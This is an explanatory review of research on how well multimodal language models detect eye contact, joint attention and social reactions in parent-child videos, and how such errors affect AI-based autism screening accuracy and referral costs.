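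In *Towards Multimodal Large-Language Models for Parent-Child Interaction*, Shi, Le and Choo (2025) tested three models on 26 YouTube videos, each showing one parent and one child. Two speech-language pathologists, therapists who treat speech and communication problems, marked where the child's joint attention was strong or poor. Joint attention overlaps with shared attention but also requires the child to be engaged with the other person.

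The models had to find such moments, give their times and describe them, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the videos. GPT-4o, which received still frames and a transcript, mentioned eye contact in 24% of its descriptions and was right about it 63% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received the whole video with sound, mentioned it in 92% and was right 44% of the time, often reporting eye contact that did not happen.

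The prompt probably contributed to this. It defined joint attention as the child making eye contact and being fully engaged with the parent, and its sample answer described a child looking at his mother. A model that followed these instructions closely would mention eye contact in nearly every answer. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

The models were even worse at timing. The stretches on which both pathologists agreed lasted about four seconds on average. Fewer than 2% of them overlapped by at least 30% with a stretch that either model proposed, where overlap is the time the two stretches share divided by the time they cover together. A model that described a look correctly would therefore usually still have given the wrong time for it.

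Shi and Choo (2025), in *Human–AI Alignment of Multimodal Large Language Models with Speech-Language Pathologists*, separated a model's observations from its judgements of the interaction. They cut 26 videos into 638 five-second segments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described where the parent and child were looking, what they did and what they said. Averaged over the videos, its descriptions were 86% accurate for gaze, 88% for actions and 87% for speech and other sounds.

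These figures are probably too high, because the researchers made the reference descriptions by correcting the model's own text, and people tend to leave plausible text unchanged. The 86% includes looks at toys and hands, so it can't be compared with the 44% and 63% for eye contact. For one video, Gemini repeatedly wrote that the child was looking at the parent when the child was clearly looking elsewhere. Relying on head direction could cause this error, but Shi and Choo did not test for it.

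To judge joint attention, two small OpenAI models read the descriptions without seeing the video and rated each segment as strong, moderate or poor. Three pathologists rated the same videos. The closest match was between GPT-4o mini, given three worked examples, and one of the pathologists. The model identified 61% of the segments she had rated strong, and 72% of its strong ratings matched hers.

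The pathologists also disagreed with each other. In one segment, a child holding a toy airplane says he wants to fly to the Bahamas but never looks at his parent. One pathologist rated this strong, another moderate and the third poor, because they weighed the same behaviour differently. A model whose rating differs from one of theirs has therefore not necessarily reported a false event. Agreement on these ratings is also easy to overestimate. The majority rating was moderate in 76% of the 615 segments where at least two pathologists agreed, so a program that always answered "moderate" would match the majority that often.

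### Missed reactions in NEST

NEST, the benchmark from which Huynh and colleagues drew their twelve-second clips of young children, is the largest test of this kind. It has 14,024 questions and 1,208 clips from homes, laboratories, classrooms and YouTube. A specialist gaze model selected about 80% of the clips because two people seemed to be looking at each other or at the same thing, so eye contact is probably more common in NEST than in ordinary footage.

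One type of question is whether, at a given second, two people are looking at each other, looking at the same object, or doing neither. The best vision-language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, answered 62% correctly, compared with 93% for people. Two specialist gaze models did only slightly better, at 63% and 65%.

Comparing the score of 62% with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers makes it look better than it is. Keye-VL 1.5, an open model, got 55% without any video and 56% with it. One of the three answers is probably correct more than half the time, so a model can score well just by favouring it. The accuracy figure also counts different errors together. A wrong answer might be a false report of mutual gaze, a failure to notice mutual gaze, or a failure to notice that both people were looking at a toy.

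NEST also includes 265 no-reaction clips as negative controls. In some, one person acts and the other does not respond, and in others nobody does anything notable. Huynh and colleagues asked the model whether the second person responded, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".

These clips were designed to test for invented reactions, but the models often missed real ones. They recognised 54% to 57% of real reactions in clips of an adult and a child, but only 39% to 40% in clips of two adults or two children. Without video, they recognised 15% to 27%.

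High precision would mean little here. About 78% of the clips contain a real reaction, so even random "yes" answers would be right about 78% of the time. Without video, the models' precision was between 51% and 78%, no better than random "yes" answers. A model with 55% recall could report a reaction in 30% of the no-reaction clips and still have 87% precision.

Balanced accuracy is more useful here because it averages the share of real reactions a model recognises and the share of no-reaction clips it correctly rejects. On the publicly available part of NEST, the 17 models averaged about 57%. If they recognised around 55% of real reactions, they correctly rejected only about 60% of the no-reaction clips. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of clips, but it suggests that the models often missed real reactions and often reported reactions that did not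 happen.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a balanced accuracy of 43%, below the 50% that a program would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". This is probably because it often answered "unclear", which counts as wrong. Qwen3.5-9B got 76%, close to the 79% for people.

The models were also better at explaining a reaction than at identifying one. Qwen3.5-27B chose the right cause of a reaction 77% of the time but the right consequence of an action only 58% of the time. People were better at consequences (94%) than causes (86%). A question about a cause, such as "Why did the child reach for the toy?", already includes the reaction, which leaves fewer plausible answers. Without the video, Qwen3.5-27B still chose the right cause 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model can therefore plausibly explain why a child reacted without having detected the reaction.

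The models' free descriptions left out most of the events in the human descriptions. GPT-5 mini included 44% of them, and Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model on this measure, included 22%. Two experts who checked a sample estimated slightly higher shares, 50% and 25%. Huynh and colleagues did not count invented statements, so these figures do not measure precision.

Training on descriptions of 485 other clips raised the recall of Qwen3.5-9B from 11% to 23%. It also corrected the false gaze report in the clip where two people watch other children read aloud. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did not improve, perhaps because the training set was too small to teach it anything new.

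The same weakness appeared in a practical trial with FIND, a coaching program that shows parents short clips of their own good responses. In each clip, the child starts an exchange and the adult responds. When given a description of one half and asked to describe the other, Qwen3.5-27B recovered 16% of the reference content for the child's part and 12% for the adult's. The prompt asked the model to describe the adult's response without asking whether there was one. FIND's editors had already chosen clips that contained a response, but on unselected footage the same prompt could lead the model to praise a parent for a look or a smile that never happened.

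### Rating eye contact in autism screening

Clinicians who assess a child for autism consider eye contact along with many other behaviours. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* (Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemini could rate these behaviours in 50 home videos from YouTube. Half the videos showed children whose parents had reported an autism diagnosis, and the rest showed neurotypical children. Seven versions of Gemini used the same scale as human raters, from 0 for typical behaviour to 3 for a marked difference.

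Azizian and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between two ratings more than small ones and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{average penalty between the two raters}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}.$$

The chance figure comes from pairing the two raters' scores at random. If the actual penalty averages 0.5 and random pairing would give 1.5, kappa is 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

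Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of eye contact agreed with clinicians' ratings at a kappa of 0.669 and with trained online workers' ratings at a kappa of 0.604. Across all behaviours, the clinicians and online workers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.559. Gemini's eye-contact ratings were therefore about as close to the clinicians' as one would expect another human rater's to be.

The model may still have detected individual looks incorrectly. Each rating summarises a video that lasts nearly three minutes on average, so a model could report a look that did not happen, miss one that did, and still give the right rating. Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors, since a model that reported too much eye contact could have the same score as one that reported too little.

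The prompt instructed the models to give their best assessment even when a behaviour was not clearly shown. This produces a complete set of ratings, but a clinician who reads a 0 for eye contact cannot tell whether the model detected typical eye contact or assumed it without evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify one girl, aged five and a half, as autistic after describing her eye contact as "natural and appropriate". It rated all her behaviours as typical in each of five runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave her high severity ratings in all five runs without naming any specific behaviour. Repeating the question would not have exposed either problem, because each model was perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's description of her eye contact may have been correct, since some autistic children make eye contact that looks typical, and the study does not report how clinicians rated hers.

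Azizian and colleagues then passed the ratings to a simple statistical classifier that uses a few behaviours, including eye contact. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings, the classifier identified 90% of the autistic children and correctly classified 89% of the others as not autistic. When the researchers removed the sound, its accuracy fell from 90% to 69%. Much of the useful evidence was evidently in speech, so a high diagnostic score is weak evidence that the model reads gaze well. The task was also easier than real screening, because the videos showed the children's faces clearly and the autistic children tended to have more pronounced signs.

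### Training on clinicians' ratings

The same model did much worse on another set of home videos. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on videos of 49 autistic and 50 neurotypical children. Without further training, it identified only 16 of the autistic children and wrongly flagged 6 of the others as autistic.

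The researchers then trained the model on 400 other videos in which clinicians had rated 30 behaviours. They withheld the diagnoses, so the model learned only to rate behaviour. Its average agreement with the clinicians (kappa) rose from 0.40 to 0.56, and agreement on joint attention rose by 0.23. After the training, the model identified 31 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 others as autistic.

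Answering "autistic" more readily would also increase both correct identifications and false referrals. But at the original ratio of 16 correct identifications to 6 false referrals, 10 false referrals would come with only about 27 correct identifications. The trained model correctly identified four more children than that, which suggests that it also became better at distinguishing autistic children from others, but four children is a small difference.

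Unlike the prompt in the earlier study, this one allowed the model to mark a behaviour as unobservable. In a separate set of 96 videos, the untrained model did so for 14% of all items even though a clinician had been able to rate them. Training reduced this share to between 3% and 6%.

A model can miss a diagnosis without missing an event in the video, because the diagnoses came from the children's records and a typical clip lasted only about 90 seconds. Clinicians' diagnostic judgements were 70% accurate, compared with 72% for the trained model, and the clinicians' published F1 implies that they identified only about half of the autistic children. Some of those children may have shown nothing unusual on camera.

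### An evidence table with a fixed scoring rule

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, found the opposite problem with a newer model. They used 43 clips of children playing at home, 12 of autistic children and 31 of typically developing children, each three to six minutes long. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a verdict without giving it any examples, its recall was 86.1%. Its specificity, the share of typically developing children it correctly cleared, was only 62.4%, so it wrongly flagged more than a third of them.

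Li and colleagues kept the model unchanged but took the final decision away from it:

1. Gemini watches the video without knowing the child's age and fills in a table of events. Each row has a start and end time, a description, a label from a fixed list, and a confidence of "certain" or "possible".
2. It also records typical behaviour, such as clear eye contact or pointing to share something, as counter-evidence.
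3. A text-only model reads the table with the child's age and lowers the confidence of any behaviour that is common at that age. It may not delete a row.
4. A fixed formula adds up the signs of autism and flags the child if the total reaches 1.5.

One rule in the first step applies to invented failures to react. The model may record that a child did not respond only if an adult first did something that called for a response, such as saying the child's name or holding out a toy, and the row must name that action. The model therefore must not record a child as ignoring people just because the child is absorbed in a game.

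The weight of each sign depends on how much more common it is in autistic children:

$$w=\ln\frac{\text{share of autistic children who show it}}{\text{share of other children who show it}}.$$

The researchers estimated these shares from earlier work at 85% and 20% for unusual or avoidant eye contact, which gives a weight of 1.45. A sign that is only "possible" counts for a quarter of its weight, repeated instances of the same sign count once, and the total for social signs cannot exceed 1.5.

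One misjudgement of eye contact therefore brings a child's total almost to the threshold, and a single "possible" note about limited facial expressions is then enough to cross it. The rule about adult actions does not prevent this, because it doesn't apply to eye contact. A reviewer can check counter-evidence, such as a row that records clear eye contact, but the formula does not subtract it from the total.

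The full system had a recall of 63.9% and a specificity of 94.6%. Adding one component at a time moved the results in both directions:

| System | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, no examples | 86.1% | 62.4% |
| With four example videos | 55.6% | 71.0% |
| With guidance on age | 91.7% | 55.9% |
| With separate observation and verdict | 41.7% | 91.4% |
| With stricter rules for evidence | 47.2% | 94.6% |
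| With the fixed formula | 63.9% | 94.6% |

The full system's gain in specificity over the direct verdict came mostly from a stricter threshold. With a threshold low enough to flag 38% of the typically developing children, the full system would identify about 86% of the autistic children, the same as the direct verdict. Recall rose by 22 percentage points from the fourth row of the table to the last with no loss of specificity, so the last two steps did improve discrimination.

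The direct verdict also changed between three identical runs for 16% of the clips, and the full system's result changed for 19%. The direct verdict wrongly flagged nine typically developing children in all three runs, but the full system flagged none of them more than twice. Three autistic children went undetected in every run because the model had recorded almost nothing in their tables, which no scoring rule could correct.

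The sample is small, and the researchers set the threshold using an earlier run on the same 43 clips. When they chose the threshold again, leaving out each clip in turn, recall fell to between 58% and 61%, and specificity was between 91% and 95%. They also did not measure how many rows in the tables were correct, so the number of recorded looks that actually happened is unknown.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

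Gemini 1.5 Flash reported too much eye contact, the models in NEST missed many reactions, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked most autistic children, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged too many typical children as autistic. These results seem contradictory partly because a positive answer in a test of eye contact means that a social event happened, while a positive result in autism screening often means that such events were missing or unusual.

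| Error about the video | Likely effect on screening |
|---|---|
| False eye contact | The child seems more typical, and the screen may miss autism |
| Missed eye contact | The child seems less typical, and the screen may flag a typical child |

A model that reports eye contact that did not happen could therefore overlook autistic children, and one that misses reactions could flag too many typically developing children. If so, the studies' results are more consistent than they look, but none of the studies tested whether errors in reporting behaviour lead to errors in diagnosis. Their diagnostic results also depend on speech, play and repetitive movements.

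Differences between models can't be the whole explanation either, because three of the studies asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly for a diagnosis and got very different results:

| Study | Videos | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | 50 from YouTube | 90% | 90% |
| Honarmand and colleagues, before training | 99 from three sources | 33% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues, with four example videos | 43 of free play at home | 67% | 75% |

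The videos differed in length, the children's ages and how obvious the signs were. The prompts and the source of the diagnoses also differed, so the table cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

Within a single study, changing how a model is questioned can reverse its errors, even with the same videos. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, a classifier that used Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings correctly classified 53% of the autistic children and 91% of the others. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the same model correctly classified 94% of the autistic children and 70% of the others. In the study by Li and colleagues, adding example videos lowered recall by 31 percentage points, and adding guidance on age then raised it by 36.

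Letting the model answer "unclear" may also affect how often it falsely reports eye contact. NEST offered that option, while the prompt that produced many false reports asked the model to find moments of eye contact. Researchers could test the effect by asking the same model about the same clips with and without the option.

None of the diagnostic scores measures false reports of eye contact. An autistic child may make eye contact, and a typical child may avoid it for three minutes. A model can also reach the right diagnosis from speech alone, even if all the eye contact it reports is false.

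### What each kind of error costs

The cost of an error depends on what happens next. Autism affects about 1 in 31 children in the United States. In an illustrative group of 1,000 children, about 32 would be autistic, and the measured rates would give these results:

| | Autistic children flagged | Autistic children missed | Other children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before training | 10 | 22 | 116 |
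| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after training | 20 | 12 | 194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct verdict | 28 | 4 | 364 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full evidence system | 20 | 12 | 52 |

The rows come from different samples, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. In every row, most referrals would be false, even for the system with 94.6% specificity. A false referral causes worry and a long, unnecessary assessment, and a child whose autism is missed may lose early help. Li and colleagues intend their system for children whom a questionnaire has already flagged. Autism is more common in that group, so more of the referrals would be correct, but a recall of 64% is still too low for a negative result to rule autism out.

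In research comparing groups of children, false events can hide a real difference between the groups. If mutual gaze occurred in 10% of frames in one group and 5% in another, Qwen3-VL-8B, at its error rates on single frames, would report it in about 46% and 43% of frames, and the two groups would look almost the same.

A human reviewer can correct false reports of eye contact more easily than missed ones. If the report gives the time of each supposed look, a therapist can check each one within seconds and reject those that did not happen. To find a look that the model missed, the therapist would have to watch the whole recording, which is the work the model was meant to save.
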